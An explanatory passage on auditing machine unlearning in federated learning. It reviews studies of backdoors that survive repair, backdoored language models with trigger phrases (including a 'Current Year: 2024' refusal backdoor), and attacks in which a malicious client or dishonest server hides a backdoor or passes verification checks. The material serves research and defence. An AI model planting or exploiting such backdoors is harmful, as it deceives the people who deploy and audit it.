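| Trigger used in training | Original trigger after BAN | New patterns after BAN | Original trigger after NAD | New patterns after NAD |
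|---|---|---|---|---|
| White square | 11.73 | 80.88 | 8.92 | 63.38 |
| Warping | 8.58 | 81.96 | 10.37 | 68.06 |
| Blended picture | 9.44 | 87.48 | 7.86 | 79.11 |
| Generated per picture | 21.13 | 74.22 | 10.43 | 85.02 |

Nearly all of these repairs worked by the usual measure, since a success rate of about 10% is expected even without a backdoor when a tenth of CIFAR-10 pictures belong to the target class. The new patterns still produced the target label most of the time. The paper's introduction reports a success rate above 90% for these patterns after repair, but none of these eight results is that high.

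A third repair fine-tuned the models on triggered pictures with their correct labels. This brought the original trigger's success rate close to chance, except for triggers generated separately for each picture, but the search often still found new patterns that worked. Abad and colleagues also tried fine-tuning on the new patterns with correct labels. Afterward, a ResNet-18 that had learned the white square as its trigger still gave the target label to 97.70% of CIFAR-10 pictures with such patterns.

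### Clean models can be fooled too

The new patterns are adversarial examples, which also work on models without a backdoor. If a search finds a pattern that makes the model classify a dog as a truck, the pattern may use the backdoor or an ordinary weakness in the model. To tell which, one has to run the same search on a model that never learned the trigger.

Abad and colleagues trained clean models but did not run the search on them. They tested these models only with the original triggers, which produced the target label at about the rate of chance. The results therefore show that the repaired models are easy to attack, but not how much of this is due to the backdoor. The size of the permitted changes is also unclear. The main text gives 32/255 and the appendix gives 8/255 as the default, and neither specifies which limit applied to the models repaired with BAN and NAD.

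Some of the paper's other results suggest that ordinary weaknesses played a large part. A standard targeted search, which ignores $d$ and only makes the target label more likely, did at least as well on unrepaired ResNet-18 models in all twelve combinations of dataset and trigger. When a search could end at any wrong label, the target label was among the least common results, and with the warping trigger on CIFAR-10 it came up only 1.03% of the time. Abad and colleagues take this to mean that the backdoor's region of feature space is far from most pictures. But if the backdoor had made the target label unusually easy to reach, the label would probably have come up more often.

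Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) made the missing comparison in an earlier study, *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*. They searched for small changes to the original trigger that would make it work again after a repair, and ran the same search on clean models. The table shows how often the changed trigger produced the target label, in per cent, averaged over several backdoors and repair methods.

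| Model and dataset | Clean models | Repaired models |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.00 | 93.92 |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 68.80 | 85.15 |
| ResNet-18, GTSRB | 53.33 | 67.14 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 39.76 | 71.04 |

The repaired models were easier to fool than clean models in every case, by about 18 percentage points on average, so the backdoor probably left something behind. But on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the combination in the previous table, Zhu and colleagues' search fooled clean models 85% of the time, so the 63% to 87% that Abad and colleagues measured would not be surprising in a model without a backdoor. The two searches differ, but Abad and colleagues had the advantage of fitting a separate pattern to each picture, while Zhu and colleagues looked for one change that worked on all pictures.

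Even the gap of 18 points may not be entirely due to the backdoor. Repair usually means fine-tuning on a small set of pictures, which could itself make a model easier to fool. Clean models that had gone through the same repair would be a better control.

For client unlearning, the natural control is the retrained model, which researchers usually already have. If a search succeeds on 80% of pictures with the unlearned model and 78% with the retrained one, the comparison gives no sign of a remaining backdoor. If the search succeeds on only 30% with the retrained model, the unlearned model has a weakness that retraining would have avoided, even if the original trigger no longer works.

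### Better evidence that something remains

Another test for a leftover backdoor is how quickly the model relearns it. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, trained repaired models for five more epochs on 1,000 pictures, only a few of which carried the trigger. Two of the best repair methods had brought the success rate close to zero, but after this training it rose back to about 82% and 85% on average. Clean models given the same training kept a low rate, so the few triggered pictures were not enough to teach the backdoor from scratch.

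This is stronger evidence than the searches, because the clean models behaved differently. It also fits the federated experiment by Nguyen, Vu and colleagues. After gradient ascent and flipping in that experiment, the backdoor came back quickly when the marked client returned.

One repair that Min and colleagues tested, fine-tuning on triggered pictures with their correct labels, did prevent relearning. Abad and colleagues could still fool models after the same kind of repair, possibly because the backdoor had largely gone and the search was using ordinary weaknesses that clean models also have. Min and colleagues' own method of altering inputs to revive a backdoor also fooled clean models until they added a penalty to prevent this. The two studies used different settings, so settling the matter would require running both tests on the same models.

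Zhu and colleagues also looked inside the repaired models. They picked out the neurons that respond most to the trigger in the backdoored model and compared their activity on triggered pictures across models. If $S_{\text{rep}}$ is the similarity between the repaired and the backdoored model in one layer, and $S_{\text{clean}}$ the similarity between a clean model and the backdoored one, the layer's score is

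$$\frac{S_{\text{rep}}-S_{\text{clean}}}{1-S_{\text{clean}}}$$

If the similarities for a layer are 0.9 and 0.4, for example, its score is 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. The backdoor existence coefficient is the average score over all layers, and it is 1 for the backdoored model and 0 for the clean one. The coefficient stayed high in many repaired models whose success rates had fallen almost to zero, and models with higher coefficients were usually easier to attack again.

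But the coefficient may exaggerate how much of the backdoor is left. A repaired model starts from the backdoored model's weights, so its neurons would resemble the originals even if the backdoor were completely gone. If the clean model was trained separately, its neurons may have unrelated functions to those in the same positions in the backdoored model, which would lower $S_{\text{clean}}$ and raise the coefficient.

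Searching for new triggers can distinguish backdoored models from clean ones if the patterns are simple enough. In a user study in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* (Sun, Agarwal and Kolter, 2020), five people with basic knowledge of machine learning looked for suspicious patches in classifiers with and without backdoors. The patches they made worked on 97% of pictures for the backdoored models and 6% for the clean ones. In a clean model, a single visible patch that works on every picture is much harder to find than a faint change calculated for one picture. The study shows that a backdoored model can respond to patterns other than its trigger, but not that it still does so after the trigger stops working, because nobody had repaired these models.

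Repair methods also differ in how well they resist searches for altered triggers. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) reports that in half of the cases tested against its method, such a search succeeded less than 50% of the time. These tests used traffic signs, on which the search by Zhu and colleagues succeeded 53% of the time even against clean models. A success rate below 50% may therefore be no worse than a clean model's.

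None of these studies used federated learning. The repairs mostly fine-tune a finished model, as some client-unlearning methods do, so those methods could plausibly leave a similar trace. FedEraser is less likely to leave one because it rebuilds the model from weights that the marked client never influenced.

### Unlearning one backdoor can suppress another

If different patterns share an internal route to an answer, removing one backdoor might also remove others. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six language models from three families. Most of the models had eight backdoors, each triggered by three unusual words. Two backdoors switched the output to French or German, two made it positive or negative, two changed it to upper or lower case, and two made the model write "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE".

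Each backdoor was removed by training the model for 20 steps on ordinary text, 1% of which contained the trigger followed by its normal continuation. A control model received the same training without any triggers, and its backdoors kept working. In the Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights, removing the German backdoor or either of the backdoors that changed the case also suppressed the French one. Removing the "Bob" backdoor barely affected the French one. The two fixed-sentence backdoors survived the removal of other kinds of backdoor almost completely.

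Bouger and colleagues suspected that removing one backdoor also removes another when the two removals change the model in similar ways. They measured how much each part of the network changed during each removal, then added up the differences between the two sets of changes. Pairs of backdoors with a small total tended to disappear together. But the measure uses only the size of each change, so it cannot distinguish between two removals that change the same part by equal amounts in opposite directions.

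These results are more hopeful than those of Abad and colleagues, since unlearning can affect triggers other than the one it targets. But they complicate tests of client unlearning, because removing one client may disable a second client's trigger while the second client's data still influence the model. The distillation step that Wu, Zhu and colleagues used on images had a similar side effect.

### Wrong answers that do not count

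An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, but a language model can word the same response in many ways. Bouger and colleagues used a language detector to check for French responses, but they checked for "MY NAME IS BOB" by searching for those exact words. A model that wrote "My name is Bob" would presumably have counted as repaired.

A 2026 experiment with a version of Llama 2 shows how much counting only exact matches can distort a result. The model had learned to answer any request containing "Current Year: 2024" with "I am sorry. I can not help with that". To remove the backdoor, the researcher subtracted a vector representing its effect from one of the model's layers. This method was about 95% effective if only exact copies of the refusal counted as failures. But at the layer where it seemed to work best, 69.5% of the answers were still refusals, missing only the first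 two words: "Sorry. I can not help with that".

A stricter measure compares $g$, the share of triggered requests that get a good answer after removal, with $g_0$, the share expected without the backdoor. The removal is then $g/g_0$ effective. The best result was 30.47% out of an expected 65.63%, or 46%, and it came from a different layer than the one exact matching had picked. The layer picked by exact matching produced only about a tenth as many good answers, which would make the removal there roughly 5% effective. Exact matching had therefore exaggerated the success and led to the wrong choice of layer.

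The 46% figure reflects both the remaining backdoor and any damage the method did to the model, because a wrong answer counts against the removal just as a refusal does. Another language model graded the answers, although a manual check of 280 answers put its accuracy at about 95%. Reporting refusals, other wrong answers and good answers separately would avoid most of the ambiguity.

In red teaming, testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) argues that the resulting attack success rates often cannot support comparisons, because they measure different things or measure them badly. A comparison of two unlearning methods would have the same problem if each method were tested with a different list of accepted answers.

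The equivalent for images is a triggered picture that the model gives neither the target label nor the true one. Balordi, Stella and colleagues found that this happened with nearly a third of triggered digits after unlearning. They also counted how many triggered digits got their true labels back, which serves the same purpose as counting good answers.

### Backdoors that appear after deletion

So far, a low success rate after unlearning has been a possible false reassurance. The rate can also be low before a deletion and rise because of it. Lu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Badfu*, showed this in a federation of five clients. One malicious client contributed a backdoor together with other data that masked it, so the global model seemed mostly normal. The client then asked the server to delete the masking data. The table gives the backdoor success rate in per cent:

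| Dataset and model | Before deletion | Retrained without the deleted data | After FedEraser |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, simple network | 24.08 | 96.95 | 90.36 |
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 19.87 | 91.96 | 68.55 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 21.55 | 99.32 | 90.76 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 11.33 | 91.02 | 49.23 |

Retraining produced the highest success rates, and FedEraser's lower rates probably mean that some of the masking effect survived. In this situation, the better the server unlearns, the stronger the backdoor becomes. DuplexGuard deliberately uses the same effect as a sign of successful deletion, but here the client keeps it secret.

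Clean accuracy changed by less than two percentage points in all four cases, so it did not reveal the backdoor. A deletion request from an ordinary client did not activate the backdoor. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the success rate fell from 21.55% to 10.22% after such a request. Training with the median instead of the average lowered the success rate before deletion to 6.55%, but it did not stop the backdoor from activating, and the rate after deletion was 96.33%.

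Someone who knew the trigger could have become suspicious earlier. Lu and colleagues excluded pictures of the target class from the test, so a clean model's success rate should be only 1% or 2%, far below 21.55%. But when they divided the data among clients differently, the rate was only 5.65% even before deletion. And an auditor who does not know the trigger cannot measure the rate.

*When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (Arazzi, Nocera and Vinod P., 2025) reports a similar effect outside federated learning. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor's success rate rose from 28.3% before deletion to between 78% and 93% after it, depending on which of five unlearning methods was used. The pictures to be deleted were unaltered, so screening the deletion request for triggers would have found nothing. The experiments did not include a model retrained without those pictures, so it is unclear how much of the rise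 comes from the deletion itself and how much from side effects of the unlearning methods.

These results show that whether a model has unlearned the data and whether it is safe are separate questions, though a backdoor test usually treats them as one. In the federated experiment, the retrained model is the correct result of the deletion, but it has a working backdoor. An unlearned model that matches it has correctly unlearned the data but is unsafe to use. An auditor who insisted on a low success rate would prefer a server that had ignored the deletion request. The danger comes from deleting only part of a client's data. If the server retrained without the malicious client altogether, the backdoor would disappear along with the data that masked it.

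An auditor also cannot assume that the server is honest. Sommer and colleagues considered a company that keeps the data and runs a backdoor defence, and their test usually caught such a company. *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) showed that a dishonest server can pass a backdoor check while keeping what it learned from the data it was supposed to delete.

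## What other tests add

A backdoor test covers only the data that carry the trigger. Other tests use the client's ordinary data, the model's weights or a record of what the server did. Xue and colleagues warn that a model can pass one test of unlearning and fail another, so passing any single test is weak evidence of unlearning.

### Membership inference with a loss threshold

Membership inference, which tries to detect training examples from a model's outputs, needs no trigger, so a client can use it on data it never marked. The simplest version relies on the loss, which is usually lower for examples the model has trained on. *Deep Unlearn* (2024), a benchmark for image classifiers, describes the general method, which is to train a classifier to tell two equally large sets of examples apart by their losses. In a test for unlearning, one set contains removed examples and the other contains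 examples the model never saw.

With only one number per example, the classifier is just a threshold. Suppose that after unlearning, five removed scans have losses of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.90, and five unseen scans have losses of 0.15, 0.30, 0.50, 0.80 and 1.20. An attacker who labels every scan with a loss below 0.25 as removed is right about three of the removed scans and four of the unseen ones, an accuracy of 70%. If unlearning had been perfect, the attack would be no better than guessing, which gives 50%. A real test needs many more scans, and the attacker has to choose the threshold on one half of them and measure accuracy on the other.

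The unseen scans must come from the same source as the removed ones. If the removed scans show children and the unseen ones show adults, the attack may only be detecting age. A client can avoid this problem by keeping some of its own scans out of training from the start.

### Exposed examples behind a good average

An attack's average accuracy can be close to 50% even when a few examples are easy to identify. Suppose there are 1,000 removed scans and 1,000 unseen ones, and the attacker recognises 20 of the removed scans with certainty and guesses on the rest. The expected accuracy is (20 + 990)/2,000, or 50.5%, which looks like successful unlearning even though 20 patients are exposed. Many researchers therefore set the threshold so that the attack wrongly flags only 1% of the unseen examples, and report how many removed examples it catches. In this case it would catch about 3% of the removed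 scans, three times as many as guessing would.

A single threshold is also a poor fit because examples differ in difficulty. A low loss on a typical scan means little, since any good model would have one, but the same loss on a rare scan suggests that the model has trained on it. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, therefore built a separate attack for each example. The attacker trains many shadow models, which imitate the model under test but whose training data the attacker knows. Some of them learned and then unlearned the example, and others never had it. If a model gives the correct label a probability of $p$, the attack uses $o=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. It fits a normal distribution to the values from each group of shadow models and calculates

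$$P(\text{removed})=\frac{\mathcal N(o;\mu_u,\sigma_u^2)}{\mathcal N(o;\mu_u,\sigma_u^2)+\mathcal N(o;\mu_n,\sigma_n^2)}$$

where $u$ stands for the models that unlearned the example and $n$ for those that never had it. Suppose the averages for a rare scan are 3 and 1, with standard deviations of 1, and the model under test gives the correct label a probability of 0.95. Then $o$ is 2.94, and the attack puts the chance that the scan was in the training data at 87%. For a typical scan with the same average in both groups, the same output would give 50%.

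Hayes and colleagues trained 256 CIFAR-10 models and had each unlearn 40 different sets of 200 pictures, all from the same class. Without unlearning, both the ordinary attack and the per-example attack were right more than 78% of the time. After the two best unlearning methods, the ordinary attack's accuracy fell below 55%, but the per-example attack beat guessing by two to three times as much. If the ordinary attack scored 54%, for instance, the per-example attack would score between 58% and 62%. The ordinary attack did worse even though it was trained on outputs from the model it was attacking.

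Unlearning can also expose data that nobody asked to remove. After one method, the attack worked better than before on nearly 70% of the pictures left in the training set. In a federation, unlearning one client could therefore reduce the privacy of the others. Unlearning too much can also expose the removed data. When researchers made a language model unlearn random strings, they were hardest to detect after two passes of training. With more passes, the strings became easy to detect again because the model had become abnormally bad at predicting them. A test that checks only for low losses would count this as successful unlearning.

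### Attacks on the most exposed examples

Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* that even per-example attacks understate the risk if the tester picks examples at random, because most examples are hard to identify. They selected pictures that the original model had strongly memorised and removed them together with well-protected ones. The table shows the share of removed CIFAR-10 pictures that their attack identified at a 1% false-alarm rate.

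| Unlearning method | Random pictures | Strongly memorised pictures, removed with protected ones |
|---|---|---|
| Pruning and fine-tuning (ℓ1-sparse) | 1% | 1.9% |
| SCRUB | 3% | 8.53% |
| Gradient ascent, then fine-tuning | 7% | 22.75% |
| Gradient ascent and fine-tuning together | 4% | 18.48% |

These figures come from single runs, so small differences mean little. SCRUB's figure in the last column averaged 11.8% over ten runs. The increase probably occurs because the methods work on batches. The average change for a batch suits most of its pictures but does not go far enough for the memorised ones.

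The study also tested whether an attacker could tell an unlearned model's response to a picture from a retrained model's, which is closer to the definition of unlearning. For the pruning method, the membership attack detected only 1.4% of the memorised pictures on average, close to chance, but the comparison with retraining detected 23.3%. Pruning hid which pictures it removed without making the model behave like a retrained one. It also lowered accuracy on memorised pictures that should have stayed to 45.10%, compared with 96.19% after retraining.

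Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, also argue that a failed membership attack does not prove forgetting, because unlearning can give removed examples features unlike those of either training data or unseen data. Their alternative needs no shadow models. It treats the features of the removed examples as a mixture,

$$F_{\text{removed}}\approx(1-\rho)\,F_{\text{trained}}+\rho\,F_{\text{unseen}}$$

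and estimates $\rho$, which is 0 if the examples still look like training data and 1 if they look unseen. The drawback is that a mixture cannot describe features that lie outside both groups, which is the very problem the paper raises. If unlearning overshoots, $\rho$ may simply stop at 1 and look like perfect forgetting.

The choice of attack can also affect which unlearning method looks best. Hayes and colleagues found that weak and strong attacks ranked the methods in much the same order, but *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) found that the ranking could change with the attack. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) points out that evaluators, unlike real attackers, want the attack to fail. Developers who test their own method therefore have little incentive to look for a stronger attack.

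Strong attacks take a lot of computation. Naderloui and colleagues trained 90 shadow models, and in a federation each of these would require a full run of federated training. *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (2026) suggests testing a whole group of examples at once, without shadow models. This suits client unlearning, where all the removed data come from one client, but a group result can again hide a few exposed examples.

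### Relearning speed

Membership inference uses only the model's current outputs, so it can miss information that remains in the weights without affecting those outputs. Brief training may make that information affect the outputs again. To test for this, the tester takes the unlearned model and a model retrained without the removed data, trains both on that data in the same way, and counts how many passes each needs to reach a given accuracy. If the unlearned model needs two passes and the retrained model needs nine, the unlearned model probably still had some of the information.

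The earlier relearning tests used triggers. Results with ordinary data are harder to interpret. Typical images resemble the remaining clients' data, so quick recovery on them is weak evidence that the model retains the departed client's influence.

A better version would use memorised pictures, train on half of them and test on the other half. The retrained model has never seen the second half, so if accuracy on those pictures recovers much more in the unlearned model than in the retrained one, this is hard to explain unless a trace remained. The two models should have similar clean accuracy beforehand, since a damaged model may improve on all pictures as soon as training resumes.

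### Distance between weights

The tester could also compare the models' weights directly. The L2 distance between two models is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their weights. One might expect a well-unlearned model to be close to a retrained one.

Wei and colleagues tested this with a CIFAR-10 model trained by ten clients and three models retrained without one of those clients. The distance from one retrained model to the original was 141.757, and its distance to another retrained model was 141.913. A server could therefore do nothing, return the original model, and be slightly closer to the first retrained model than the second one is. The Kullback–Leibler divergence was no more useful, at about 0.1055 in both cases. Neither was the angle between weight vectors, because those of the retrained models were almost at right angles to each other.

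One reason for this is chance in training. Another, which Hayes and colleagues mention, is that networks with different weights can compute the same function. Suppose one neuron has an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 2, and its neighbour has weights of 5 and 3. Swapping the two neurons changes the weights by a distance of $\sqrt{4^2+4^2+1^2+1^2}$, or about 5.8, but doesn't change any output.

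### Guarantees by construction

The distance between the weights of an unlearned model and a retrained one is more meaningful if training has only one best solution, because all retrained models then end up near the same weights. Certified unlearning uses such models to prove a limit on how far the unlearned model can be from a retrained one. The guarantee covers all of the client's data, including examples that were never tested.

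The simplest case is a model whose loss is quadratic in its weights. Let $\hat w$ be the best weights for all the data and $R$ the average loss on the remaining data. The best weights without the departed client are then exactly one Newton step away:

$$w^-=\hat w-\left(\nabla^2R(\hat w)\right)^{-1}\nabla R(\hat w)$$

Suppose five hospitals have one measurement each, 2, 4, 4, 6 and 14, and the model is a single number $w$ with the loss $(y-w)^2$. The best $w$ is the average, 6. If the last hospital leaves, the average loss over the other four has slope 4 and curvature 2 at $w = 6$. Dividing the slope by the curvature gives a step of 2, which moves $w$ to 4, the average of the remaining measurements.

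Deep networks do not have a quadratic loss, so Jin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Forgettable Federated Linear Learning with Certified Data Unlearning*, replace the network with a linear approximation around pretrained weights $w_*$:

$$\tilde f(x;w)=f(x;w_*)+\langle\nabla_w f(x;w_*),\,w-w_*\rangle$$

The clients train this approximation with a squared-error loss. When one of them leaves, the server carries out the Newton step without the remaining clients' help. It can do this because all the clients' gradients sum to zero at the optimal weights, so the remaining clients' gradients must sum to the negative of the departing client's last gradient. The server has to approximate the curvature, so the result does not exactly match the retrained model, but the paper proves an upper bound on the L2 distance between them.

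To get this guarantee, the federation must choose the method before training and find pretrained weights that already suit the task. It also needs at least one trustworthy client that will never leave, because that client's data help set the starting point. The server has to see each client's gradient, which rules out ordinary secure aggregation. Jin and colleagues also assume that all the clients' data come from the same distribution, which is unlikely for a children's hospital and a cancer clinic. The proof compares the result with a retrained linear model, and a federation that wanted an ordinary deep network would have to accept any difference in accuracy.

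Dividing the clients into separate groups guarantees exact unlearning without requiring linear models. Each group trains its own model, and the models vote on the answer. When a client leaves, only its group has to retrain. But if ten hospitals form five groups, each model is trained on only a fifth of the data, which may be too little for a good model.

### Proof of process

A certificate is useless to a departing client if the server never runs the method. Nguyen, Tuler de Oliveira and colleagues distinguish between correctness and completeness. Proofs of process address correctness, meaning that the server followed the agreed procedure. Tests of a model's behaviour address completeness, meaning that the client's influence is gone.

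A zero-knowledge proof can show that the server did a calculation correctly without revealing the data. Such proofs are strong but slow to produce for large models. Secure hardware is much faster. A protected part of the processor signs a report that it has loaded the right code, but the report does not guarantee that the code ran to the end without interference. The protected memory is also often too small for a large model. A shared ledger can store fingerprints of every update so that nobody can alter the history later, but it does not show that the calculations were right.

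*Client-Verifiable and Efficient Federated Unlearning in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents VerFU, a scheme for networks in which drones act as servers and devices such as cameras and vehicles are the clients. VerFU is designed for a server that trains honestly but may skip an unlearning request to save work or keep a valuable contribution. Each client encrypts its updates and records a hash of each one, a short fingerprint that the client cannot change afterwards. Multiplying the hashes of two updates gives the hash of their sum.

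A small example shows how the check works. Let the hash of a number $m$ be the remainder when $3^m$ is divided by 17. If two clients' updates are 2 and 5, their hashes are 9 and 5. The product of the hashes is 45, which leaves a remainder of 11, the same as the hash of the updates' sum, 7. If the server correctly removes the first update, the total becomes 5, and multiplying the hash of that total by the first client's hash gives 11 again. If the server leaves the total at 7, the product is 11 × 9 = 99, which leaves a remainder of 14 instead of 11, so the client knows the update wasn't correctly removed. Real schemes use numbers so large that finding a false match is practically impossible. Xu and colleagues report that their scheme adds little communication and that checking takes little computation.

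The check confirms that the server subtracted the client's updates, but even a correct subtraction does not produce the model that retraining without the client would, as the example with five hospitals showed. A server can also prove that it produced an unlearned model and still keep its copy of the old one.

### An audit of one client in ten

These tests are more informative in combination. The following audit combines methods from this section and earlier ones, and no existing standard prescribes it. Suppose ten hospitals want to know whether an unlearning method works before they rely on it. One of them acts as the departing client. It has 10,000 scans, uses a random 5,000 for training and holds out the rest for comparison. From the first round, 500 of the training scans carry a trigger, and the others are unaltered. A second hospital, which will stay, plants a different trigger. Both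 triggers have the same target label so that they do not suppress each other.

The auditor needs four models. The first is the original model, trained with all ten hospitals. The second is the original after the unlearning method has been applied. The third is the original after the other nine hospitals continue ordinary training for as many rounds as the method uses. The fourth is retrained from scratch without the departing hospital. The auditor repeats this 20 times with new random splits of the 10,000 scans, so that each scan is in training about half the time. This makes a per-example membership attack possible and shows how much the results vary by chance.

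The figures in this table are invented to show what the results might look like. The trigger tests exclude scans from the target class. The memorised scans are the 5% of unaltered scans with the highest memorisation scores, which the auditor computes with retrained models from other repetitions to avoid a biased selection.

| Measure | Original | Trained further | Unlearned | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
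| Clean accuracy | 90% | 91% | 89% | 90% |
| Success rate of the departing hospital's trigger | 96% | 60% | 1% | 1% |
| Its triggered scans that get their true label | 3% | 35% | 88% | 89% |
| Success rate of the second hospital's trigger | 95% | 95% | 94% | 95% |
| Accuracy on memorised scans | 100% | 99% | 62% | 25% |
| Removed scans caught with 1% false alarms | 25% | 22% | 9% | 1% |
| Memorised scans recovered after brief training on others | 100% | 99% | 80% | 28% |

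Both the membership attack and the relearning test show that the model retains information about the departing hospital's patients after this method is applied. Accuracy on the memorised scans has also moved only about halfway from the original model's level to the retrained model's. A backdoor test alone would have given the method a perfect score, because the trigger no longer works, the model labels the triggered scans correctly again, and further training cannot explain the change.

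Other patterns would point to other problems:

| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The unlearned model resembles the one trained further | The unlearning step had little effect of its own |
| The model trained further already resembles the retrained one | The client's influence fades by itself, so the audit cannot show whether the method works |
| The trigger still works, but the other measures match retraining | The marked data are harder to remove than the ordinary data, and the method has failed for them |
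| The trigger fails, but few triggered scans get their true label | The trigger still disrupts the model, or the method has damaged it, in which case clean accuracy should also be low |
| The second hospital's trigger stops working too | The method removes backdoors in general and does not target the departing client |
| Accuracy on memorised scans is below the retrained model's, and the membership attack succeeds | The method has gone too far, and unusually high losses give the removed scans away |
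| All measures match retraining | These tests found no remaining influence, although one smaller than the variation between retrained models could go unnoticed |

If the trigger has stopped working, the auditor can also search for alternative triggers in the unlearned and retrained models. The distance between the two models' weights is not worth measuring here.

The 20 repetitions require 40 complete training runs, half with all the hospitals and half without the departing one, so the audit is suited to approving a method in advance. A hospital that actually leaves cannot repeat the audit, but it can test its backdoor trigger and compare the model's loss on the scans it used for training with the loss on scans it held back. A proof of process is most useful then, because it can show that the server ran the method that passed the audit.
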